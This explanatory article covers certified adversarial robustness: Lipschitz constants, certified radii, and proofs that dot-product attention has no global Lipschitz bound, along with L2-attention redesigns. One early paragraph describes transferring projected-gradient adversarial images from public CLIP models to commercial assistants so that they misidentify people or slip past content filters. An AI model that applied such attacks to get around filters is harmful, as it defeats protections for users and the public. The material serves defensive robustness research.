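# Transformers with bounded Lipschitz constants and certified robustness to adversarial inputs

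## Adversarial inputs, certificates and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Almost every kind of neural network has this weakness, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. One family of defences limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. It then uses this limit, called the network's Lipschitz constant, to prove that no alteration smaller than a certain size can change the network's answer. The method works well for simpler image classifiers but badly for standard transformers because of their design.

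### Why surviving known attacks is not a proof

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early instances to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had demonstrated them against the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an efficient way to produce them for neural networks. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights so that its error falls. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels and changes them to raise the error. The usual version, projected gradient descent, repeats this step many times and brings the image back within a set limit whenever the total change exceeds it.

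This requires the model's weights, but an attacker without them can craft the perturbation on a public model, and it often transfers to the target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain projected gradient descent against a set of public CLIP models, which match images with text, and sent the results to commercial assistants including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to pass one person off as another or to evade content filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. The assistants followed their rules and faithfully described what they perceived, but they misperceived the image, so training them to refuse harmful requests does not help.

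Most proposed defences have failed once someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Adversarial inputs still existed for these defences, but the standard gradient-based search could not find them.

A later case shows how far a defence's measured accuracy can fall under stronger attacks. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines the votes of several layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Under AutoAttack, a standard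 suite of attacks, the defended network kept 61.8% accuracy. A longer gradient attack lowered this to 54.0%. Crafting the perturbations on a copy of the network with a simpler voting rule lowered it to 32.6%, averaging the gradient over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. An earlier version of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' attack had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) cut another defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 54.90% to 6.08% by computing the full gradient where the original evaluation had approximated it.

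Even a thorough attack cannot prove that a model is robust. An attack searches for a point where the prediction changes, and finding one gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial input. A guarantee needs a lower bound on that distance, which an attack cannot provide because a failed search establishes nothing about the points it did not try. Adversarial training, which feeds attacked examples back into training with their correct labels, has held up better than most defences, but it has the same gap because the attack used in training only approximates the worst case.

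### A transformer block

To bound how much a perturbation can change the output, we have to follow it through the network. A transformer splits its input into a list of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a small square patch of the image in a vision transformer. The network turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, then passes the list of vectors through a stack of blocks with the same design.

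Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives a weighted average of a further set of vectors, the values. If the rows of a matrix X hold the tokens, a single attention head computes

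softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V

where the three W matrices are learned and d is a fixed scaling dimension. The feed-forward layer then treats each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Each of these layers has a normalisation layer, usually placed before it in current designs, that rescales a token's features to a standard size. Each also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output, so the layer contributes a correction to the running result. The model's final output is one score per class for an image classifier, or one score per possible next token for a language model.

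### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 3, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever one starts.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of length, and L depends on which norm is used. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of squared changes. The maximum norm takes the largest single change, and the 8/255 above is a limit in this norm. L can differ greatly between the two norms in high dimensions. For example, suppose a function adds up all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). Changing every value by 0.01 can shift the sum by 30.72, so the constant under the maximum norm is 3,072. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.01 can shift the sum by at most 0.01 × √3,072,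 or about 0.55, so the Euclidean constant is about 55. For the same reason, a guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in the other. A change of 8/255 in every colour value, for instance, has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Most work on Lipschitz certificates uses the Euclidean norm.

For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. W turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the longest half-axis. The added vector doesn't affect the constant, because it shifts all outputs equally. Common activation functions have small constants. The constant of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects the constant of the sigmoid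 function, often given as 1, to 1/4.

Lipschitz bounds multiply under composition. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ · L₂. When a network adds two functions, their bounds add, so a residual connection around a layer with constant L gives at most 1 + L. These rules make it quick to compute a Lipschitz bound for a whole network from the bounds for its layers.

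The bound may be far above the true constant, however, because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction the previous one stretched most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second, the product rule gives 2 × 2 = 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a purely linear network of 110 layers with a true constant of about 235 and a product bound of about 10¹⁰. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, so in practice people use bounds.

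### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Its margin M is the gap between the two highest scores. (If the network ends in a softmax, the scores are the inputs to the softmax.) Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the vector of scores by some vector Δ. If the map from inputs to scores has Lipschitz constant L, the length of Δ is at most L · ‖δ‖.

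How much of the winner's lead can a change of that length destroy? Movement in the scores of uninvolved classes is wasted. The most damaging Δ splits its length equally between the winner and one rival, lowering the winner's score by ‖Δ‖/√2 and raising the rival's by the same amount. The lead then shrinks by √2 · ‖Δ‖, and no other Δ of equal length does worse. So after the perturbation the winner still leads every rival by at least

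M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖

which stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Any upper bound on L can replace it, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. Using another norm changes only the factor √2. Under the maximum norm it becomes 2, because both scores can then move by the full amount at once.

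If a network's top two scores on an image are 4.0 and 1.2, the margin is 2.8. The certified radius is 2.8/√2, about 1.98, if L = 1, and about 0.198 if L = 10. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly test at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.141, so the prediction is certified at that radius in both cases. With this margin, it would no longer be certified once L exceeded about 14.

The radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose it so that the Euclidean ball would have roughly the same volume as a maximum-norm ball of radius 2/255. The paper's formula, √(d/π) · 2/255, where d is the number of input values, gives 36/255 when d is 1,024, the number of pixels in the image. Counting all 3,072 colour values would give about 63/255. Perturbations of either size are tiny. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by about two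 thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale.

### Certification, verification and certified accuracy

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses "certification" to mean that a program takes an input and returns a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change. In verification, the radius is fixed in advance. A verifier receives the network, an input and the radius, and either proves that the prediction holds throughout that radius or returns "unknown". A complete verifier also produces a counterexample whenever the prediction does not hold. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so most current verifiers solve a relaxed and incomplete version of the problem. A Lipschitz certificate takes very little computation by comparison. Once L is known, it requires only one run of the network to find the margin, followed by a division.

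To summarise a network's robustness in one figure, researchers fix a radius and report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. The network's true robust accuracy is at least this share and at most its accuracy under attack.

That holds only if the certifying program correctly computes what the theorem requires. Power iteration, the standard method for computing a spectral norm, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known certified network. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at radius 1.58, although adversarial inputs within that distance existed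 for an even larger share of the test set.

### Four distinctions

Robustness and certifiability are independent. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a network trained with heavy data augmentation may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a closed formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but the classifier is still fragile if those distances are small.

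A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat a dog with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will label every nearby image a dog too. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. This check needs known labels, so it can be done on a test set but not on new inputs in use.

A Lipschitz function need not be differentiable, although people often describe Lipschitz functions as smooth. ReLU, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but is not differentiable at zero. A differentiable function is Lipschitz exactly when its gradient is bounded. The function x² is differentiable everywhere but has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Like x², dot-product attention is differentiable everywhere but has an unbounded gradient.

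The word "smooth" causes trouble again with randomised smoothing, which does not involve a smoother architecture. It takes any classifier at all, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, and returns the class that wins the vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes under it, the certified Euclidean radius is

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

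where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 this comes to about 0.32. There is a real connection to Lipschitz constants, because averaging over noise gives the function Φ⁻¹(p) a constant of at most 1/σ whatever the underlying classifier looks like. But the guarantee belongs to the voting procedure and does not extend to the original network. It also holds only with high probability, since one must estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. Delattre and Cao put the usual cost at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. More noise buys a larger radius and lowers accuracy on clean images.

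### Why a finite constant is not enough

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but this alone is little evidence of robustness. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) gives a short argument for this. Dividing all the scores of a network with constant L by L produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions and the same adversarial inputs. The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the constant, which the division leaves unchanged. In the worked example with L = 10, the scores 4.0 and 1.2 become 0.40 and 0.12, and the margin falls from 2.8 to 0.28, but the radius is still 0.198.

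This ratio is poor in ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard ResNet-56, a convolutional image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image itself, which suggests high confidence, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. This drop implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 or so. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

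A certificate can also be small because the computed bound is loose, even when the network is fairly robust. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound on the Lipschitz constant that was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, but an attack needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97 to fool the same network, and most of the gap between the two lengths came from the loose bound.

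Their remedy was to include the certificate in training. Each training step computes a bound on L and adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class before calculating the loss, where c is the desired radius. The loss is then low only if the right class's original score exceeds all the others by more than this amount. Inflating all the scores does not help, because the added amount grows with them. On the same small classifier, this training widened the margins and also tightened the bound, whose looseness fell from a factor of 40 to about 1.4. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, more than the distance at which the attack had broken the ordinary version.

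Later variants include a hinge loss, which penalises only examples whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius. GloRo (2021) adds a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε, so the predicted class scores highest exactly when the prediction is certified. Another recent loss puts less weight on examples whose margin is already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

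All of them give up some accuracy for a larger certified radius. If c is very large, the network does best by giving every input the same answer, which makes it stable but useless as a classifier. On photographs of house numbers, Tsuzuku and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4% for a median radius of 0.029. Aiming for a larger radius, with a small change to the architecture, raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy by another ten points. The data also limit the radius. A certified radius never exceeds the distance to the decision boundary, so if two images of different classes lie a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly, their radii cannot add up to more than D.

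Béthune and colleagues argue that the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks comes more from the loss than from the constraint itself. They trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on randomly assigned labels, so it can represent very complicated boundaries. Because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores freely, the result of training depends on the temperature, a number that multiplies the scores inside the usual cross-entropy loss. Training favours accuracy when the temperature is high and a large average certificate when it is very low. For some data, the classifier that maximises the average certificate is barely more accurate than chance. With a well-chosen temperature or margin setting, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which shows that the default settings had lowered accuracy. The trade-off remains, though, because the settings that give the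 best accuracy give smaller certificates.

Networks designed for certification usually fix the Lipschitz constant at 1 by construction, for instance by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal so that all its singular values equal 1, and rely on the training loss to increase the margins. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to between one and two billion parameters. Its network passes information between image positions by fixed shifts of the feature grid and contains no dot-product attention. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the product rule cannot give a finite bound for a network that contains it.

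## Why standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any p-norm, a family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. For any number K, some pair of inputs produces outputs more than K times as far apart as the inputs. This is because the derivative of one output token with respect to one input token contains a variance that has no upper bound.

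### Reducing attention to its nonlinear part

If A stands for W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d, a single attention head computes

softmax(X A Xᵀ) X W_V.

Let P be the matrix of softmax weights, where row i holds the weights that token i gives to all n tokens. The output is P X W_V. Multiplying by W_V is linear and has a finite Lipschitz constant, and a layer with several heads only combines their outputs linearly. Kim and colleagues therefore set both aside and study the map from X to PX. This map would be linear if P were fixed, but P depends on X.

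### The derivative when each token is one number

Suppose each token is a single number x_i, so that A is a single number a. Token i gives token j the score a·x_i·x_j, and its output is

y_i = Σ_j p_ij x_j, where p_ij = exp(a x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(a x_i x_k).

A small increase in x_i changes y_i in two ways. The first is direct: x_i is one of the numbers in the average, and it counts with weight p_ii. The second is through the weights, because the increase changes the scores. Softmax raises a weight if its score grows faster than the weighted average of the scores, and lowers it otherwise. The score for token j grows at the rate a·x_j. If a is positive, weight therefore moves from the tokens below y_i to the tokens above it, and y_i changes at a rate of a times

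Σ_j p_ij (x_j − y_i)².

This sum is the variance of the tokens under token i's attention weights, written Var_i below. One correction is needed because token i's score with itself, a·x_i², grows twice as fast as the others. The full derivative is

∂y_i/∂x_i = a · Var_i + a · p_ii · x_i · (x_i − y_i) + p_ii.

When x_i is zero, all of token i's scores are zero, whatever the other tokens are, so all its weights equal 1/n. The middle term of the derivative vanishes because it contains x_i, leaving a times the ordinary variance of the tokens, plus 1/n. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the derivative is unbounded.

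For example, take the three tokens 0, t and −t with a = 1. The weights are 1/3 each, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2t²/3. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

2t²/3 + 1/3,

which is about 67 at t = 10 and about 6,667 at t = 100. The matrix of all such derivatives is called the Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as any single entry of it, so it has no upper limit either.

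The output itself always stays between −t and t because it is an average of the tokens. The following values for t = 100 show what happens as the first token moves away from zero.

| First token | First output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,667 |
| 0.01 | 57.5 | 4,244 |
| 0.05 | 99.3 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 99.995 | 0.46 |

The output moves by about t while the first token moves by a few multiples of 1/t, so the ratio of the output's movement to the token's grows like t².

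### Tokens with many features

In a real transformer, each token is a vector, so the derivative of one output token with respect to one input token is a matrix. The variance becomes the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights, multiplied by A. When token i is the zero vector, its weights are again uniform, so the diagonal of the covariance matrix contains the ordinary variance of each feature, which has no upper limit.

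Some transformers, such as the language model BERT, add a fixed bias vector to each query and key. Kim and colleagues show that attention still has no global Lipschitz constant with these biases. If W_Q has full rank, some token has a query that cancels the bias, and that token gives uniform weights just as the zero token did. They also checked the theorem numerically by searching for inputs that maximise the norm of the Jacobian. The norm diverged for dot-product attention.

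### Softmax is not the cause

Softmax has a small Lipschitz constant even though it contains exponentials, so it does not by itself explain the steep slopes. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had claimed 1/4.

The Jacobian of softmax is diag(s) − s sᵀ, where s is the vector of outputs. The absolute values in row i add up to 2·s_i·(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its columns. The largest row sum is the Jacobian's ∞-norm and the largest column sum is its 1-norm, so both norms are at most 1/2, and a standard interpolation inequality extends this bound to every p-norm in between. No smaller constant works, because the Jacobian's norm approaches 1/2 when two outputs are close to 1/2 and the rest are close to zero. *Pay Attention to Attention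 Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) independently derives the upper bound of 1/2 for the Euclidean norm.

Nair also perturbed the attention scores inside three vision transformers and two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. The softmax output never changed by more than half as much as its input, but the ratio reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, so trained models do operate where softmax is steepest.

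The slope is unbounded because attention multiplies tokens together before the softmax and multiplies the resulting weights by tokens after it. In the three-token example, moving the first token by a small amount ε changes its scores with the other two tokens by tε and −tε. The softmax turns these into weight changes of tε/3 and −tε/3. The layer then multiplies the weights by tokens of size t, which adds a second factor of t, and the output moves by 2t²ε/3. A product of two functions can lack a finite Lipschitz constant even if both functions have one. For example, x has a constant of 1, but x² = x · x has no finite constant.

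*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives a bound with the same two factors. It treats the queries q, keys k and values v as the inputs and, under its own choice of norm, bounds the constant of attention by

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

If the queries, keys and values all have norms of at most 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz. For larger norms, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with the norm of the values times the norm of the queries or keys.

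### The objection that real inputs are bounded

The proof relies on arbitrarily large tokens, which no real model receives because pixel values have a fixed range and vocabularies are finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes from this that restricting attention to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice.

The objection is correct that a constant then exists, because dot-product attention has a continuous gradient and any such function has a finite Lipschitz constant on a ball of fixed radius. Kim and colleagues agree but add that proving a constant exists does not determine its size. They also point out that later attention layers receive the output of earlier layers rather than the image or text itself, and the range of that output depends on the earlier layers' weights.

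Normalisation layers largely remove this second difficulty, because they hold every token that enters attention to a size that depends only on their own learned parameters. The size of the constant remains the main question. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if each of the n tokens has Euclidean length at most R, the constant of a single head is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

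where ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. The bound grows like the square root of the sequence length and, once ‖A‖R² is large, like the square of the token size. If ‖W_V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000 tokens. Raising R to 10 lifts the figure for 100 tokens from 39 to about 3,470.

Yudin and colleagues later tightened this to ‖W_V‖ · √n · (1 + 2‖A‖R²), which gives 30 and 2,010 for the two 100-token cases. Both bounds are far tighter than an older one that Luo and colleagues list beside them. The older bound contains the factor n(n + 1) and the squared length of the whole input, so it gives about two million for 100 tokens of length 1 when the weight matrices also have norm 1.

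### When attention reaches the square-root rate

The square root appears because many tokens can attend to the same token. Suppose all n tokens put nearly all their weight on one of them. If that token moves by ε, all n outputs move by about ε, so the Euclidean length of the combined change is about √n · ε.

Castin and colleagues construct inputs of this kind. If A has a negative eigenvalue, they place one token at distance R along its eigenvector and all the others at distance R in the opposite direction. Every other token then has a high score with the lone token and a low score with its own group. If A has a large enough positive eigenvalue, they use that eigenvector and place the others halfway towards the lone token. With W_V equal to the identity, both constructions lead to the lower bound

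√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−2γR²)),

where γ is the larger of two numbers: the most negative real eigenvalue of A with its sign reversed, and one eighth of the largest. The exponential term stays small until the sequence becomes enormous. As long as n is at most 1 + e^(2γR²), the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2. Castin and colleagues found values of γR² on the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. At γR² = 100 the condition allows more than 10⁸⁶ tokens, so every real sequence meets it.

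This is a worst case over all inputs of a given length. With W_V again equal to the identity, a sequence of n identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of 1 for any n.

The bound is loose, but the true constant is also large. In an example with 100 tokens of length at most 10, where A and W_V are the identity, ‖A‖R² is 100. If one token is at zero, 50 are at distance 10 in some direction and 49 are at distance 10 in the opposite direction, the variance argument gives a slope of 99. The true constant therefore lies between 99 and Yudin and colleagues' bound of 2,010. If this is the only attention layer in a network, nothing else in the network stretches distances, and the margin is 2.8, as in the earlier example, the bound gives a certified radius of about 0.001. Even the exact constant would give a radius of at most 0.02, compared with the usual test radius of 0.141.

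### Very long sequences and masked attention

The square-root bound goes to infinity with the length of the sequence. Castin and colleagues give a second bound that does not depend on length:

‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²).

They obtain the second bound by treating the sequence as a probability distribution over token positions, so that adding tokens only makes the distribution finer. However, this bound grows exponentially in R². With ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 1, it is about 30, and it is tighter than their square-root bound from about 60 tokens onwards. With ‖A‖R² = 10, it is about 15 billion, and it is tighter only beyond roughly 10¹⁷ tokens. Since ‖A‖ is at least as large as γ, the trained models they measured are even further from the point where the second bound would help.

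Little of the exponential growth comes from loose analysis. Castin and colleagues found sequences of about e^(2γR²) tokens at which attention's local Lipschitz constant is at least about (γR²/2) · e^(γR²). In these sequences, one token again stands apart from a cluster of all the others.

Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues were the first to analyse its Lipschitz constant. Their square-root bound still holds, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, and so does the bound for very long sequences. Masked attention has no global Lipschitz constant either, because the last token still attends to the whole sequence. If the three tokens from the example are ordered t, −t, 0, the last output has the same derivative, 2t²/3 + 1/3.

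### Typical inputs and measurements on trained models

Very steep slopes occur only for special arrangements of tokens. Castin and colleagues multiply all the tokens in a fixed sequence by a growing factor R. For some sequences, such as those with a zero token, the slope grows like R². But these sequences form a set of measure zero, so a randomly drawn sequence has no chance of being one of them. For all others, the slope levels off at a limit of at most ‖W_V‖ · √n. As the tokens grow, each one's attention weight concentrates on its best match, and small movements no longer change the weights. In the last row of the table above, where the first token is at 0.1 instead of 0, nearly all its weight is on the token at 100, and the derivative is 0.46 instead of 6,667.

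Attention weights in a trained model usually concentrate on a few tokens rather than exactly one, so this limit is too simple. Castin and colleagues therefore measured the local Lipschitz constant directly in attention layers of BERT and GPT-2. They cut text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ran the model on them, and recorded the input vectors to a given attention layer. They then used power iteration on the Jacobian to find the largest factor by which the layer stretches a very small change to that input.

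On real text, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), both in BERT, with and without masking, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. At this rate, going from 2 tokens to 100 multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with about 7 at the worst-case rate. On sequences built like the worst-case examples above, the constant for the same layers grew like √n. For BERT, the token vectors in these sequences were about as large as those from real text. The random GPT-2 showed the full rate only with token vectors of length 100, while those from real text had a mean length of about 28.

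In a pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n on real text. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed token size. The model's learned position encodings make token size depend on sequence length, even after normalisation, so R changes with n.

These experiments fed the worst-case vectors directly into the attention layer, and there is no evidence that any actual text would produce them. The sequences were also short, and the n^(1/4) rate may not hold for the prompts that current language models read, which are thousands of times longer.

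Sequence length matters less for image models, which usually split every image into the same number of patches. With 196 patches, √n is a fixed factor of 14. Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the attention output by their square-root bound in that case. For text of varying length, a divisor that covers every length would have to come from the exponential bound, and it would leave attention with almost no effect on short sequences.

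### What the theorem implies about a trained model

The theorem covers one attention layer over all possible inputs, so it does not show that any particular transformer is fragile. In a trained network, the inputs where the layer's output changes fastest may never reach it. Even if they do, later layers may discard the part of the output that changes. A finite Lipschitz constant also does not make a network robust, as the ResNet-56 in the previous section shows.

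However, Kim and colleagues found practical effects, one of which concerns residual connections. If f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, a simple iteration recovers x from x + f(x). They tried this with randomly initialised attention layers on 64 tokens, one of them zero and the rest random, and scaled the attention output by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. The iteration failed to recover the inputs for dot-product attention, but it succeeded for a distance-based attention with a finite Lipschitz constant once the factor was small enough.

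The lack of a global Lipschitz constant also makes transformers harder to train. On a small character-level language task with a fixed learning rate, transformers with dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while versions with distance-based attention trained stably at 18, the deepest that fitted on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the large Jacobian of dot-product attention. Practitioners routinely train much deeper transformers with dot-product attention, usually by varying the learning rate on a careful schedule.

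For certification, the product rule works only if token size is bounded at every attention layer. The resulting Lipschitz bound grows roughly with the square of that limit, and a certificate holds only if the tokens provably stay within the limit for every perturbation the certificate covers. Measuring token sizes on a test set is not enough, because an attacker can choose an input that produces larger ones.

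## Redesigned attention with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Several groups have redesigned attention to give it a finite Lipschitz constant. Most of them keep the softmax and change the steps before or after it, where multiplying tokens together makes the slope unbounded. Some of the resulting bounds hold for every input, and others only for tokens of limited size. Most of the changes also restrict which tokens a layer can attend to, or how selectively it can attend to them.

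### Scoring tokens by distance

Kim and colleagues paired their proof about dot-product attention with a replacement, L2 attention. It scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between one's query and the other's key:

p_ij ∝ exp(−‖W_Qᵀ x_i − W_Kᵀ x_j‖² / √d)

The weights p_ij for each token i again sum to one, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. A token attends most to the tokens whose keys are closest to its query, and the weight decreases with distance as a Gaussian.

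With dot products, the slope is unbounded because the variance of the tokens under the attention weights has no limit. With distances, and with the same matrix for queries and keys, a distant token has almost no weight. If its scaled distance from token i is z, it adds at most z² · e^(−z²) to the average squared distance from token i, and this term shrinks towards zero as z grows. Kim and colleagues showed that the average is largest when the other n − 1 tokens all lie at the same distance, with z² = 1 + c, where c solves

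c · e^(c + 1) = n − 1.

The average squared distance is then c, and the variance is at most c. For three or more tokens, c is at most the natural logarithm of n.

For the tokens 0, t and −t from the previous section, the slope of the first output with dot-product attention is about 67 at t = 10. With L2 attention and all weight matrices equal to 1, the variance peaks at 0.46 when t is about 1.2. At t = 10 the slope is almost exactly 1, because the first token attends only to itself.

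The guarantee fails if the query and key matrices differ. Suppose each token is a single number, its query is twice that number and its key is the number itself. For two tokens at t and 3t, the first token's query is 2t and the two keys are t and 3t. Both keys are at distance t from the query, so both weights are 1/2, however large t is. Moving the second token outwards by a small ε increases its key's squared distance from the query by about 2tε, which moves about tε/2 of the weight to the first token. Because the tokens are about 2t apart, this shifts the first output by about t²ε, so the output's slope with respect to the second token again grows like t². Kim and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs whenever the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix.

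Tying the two matrices prevents this, because each token's key then equals its query. The token is at distance zero from itself, so its weight on itself is much larger than its weight on any distant token. Tying also limits the layer, because no other token can get more weight than the token itself. A head can therefore put at most half its weight on any one other token, whereas a dot-product head can put nearly all its weight on another token.

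L2 attention also needs to remove the features that its scores do not depend on. A head usually projects each token to fewer dimensions, so two tokens can have identical queries but differ by any amount in the features that the projection discards. Averaging those features would make the variance unbounded again. Kim and colleagues therefore remove them by multiplying the averaged tokens by W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d before applying W_V.

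### The size of the L2 bound

For one head whose query, value and output matrices have spectral norms of 1, the Euclidean bound is

√n · (4c + 1) / √d.

A common vision transformer has 197 tokens, 196 for image patches and one that collects information for the prediction. For n = 197, c is about 3.14 and 4c + 1 is about 13.5. With d = 64, the bound for a single layer is 14.04 × 13.5 / 8, or about 24.

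The bound for L2 attention is much lower than the bound for dot-product attention, mostly because L2 attention has a smaller output. For normalised tokens with 64 features, which have a length of about 8, the bound of Yudin and colleagues is about 239 for a dot-product head with the same dimensions and unit weight norms. The extra multiplication in L2 attention shrinks the values by a factor of at least 8, and scaling the output back up would raise the L2 bound to about 190. The main advantage of L2 attention is that its bound holds for tokens of any size, so there is no need to prove a limit on token size at every layer.

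The bound still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n. With 10,000 tokens, the same layer has a bound of about 330. In the maximum norm, the bound grows only logarithmically. Kim and colleagues tested the logarithmic rate by searching for the steepest slopes they could find in sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens. The slopes rose at nearly the same rate as the bound, although a gap remained. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) cites the dependence on input size as a reason tight bounds are hard to get from L2 attention. Its certified image classifier uses partial shifts of feature channels instead of attention.

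### What L2 attention costs in accuracy

Kim and colleagues compared L2 and dot-product attention on character-level language modelling with Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the next character, so lower is better. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices performed almost the same as dot-product attention. Tying the matrices made the result slightly worse. Giving the tied model as many parameters as the untied one did not help, so having fewer parameters does not fully explain the worse result.

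They also tested a version that divides each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, which makes the layer at most 1-Lipschitz. They did this to build invertible networks, and they used the bound for the maximum norm because it was tighter. This version was noticeably worse at equal depth but caught up when they added layers. The scores below are from training with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | Score with 2 layers | Best score | Layers at best score |
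|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 8 |
| L2, tied | 1.168 | 1.008 | 12 |
| L2, tied and divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.029 | 16 |

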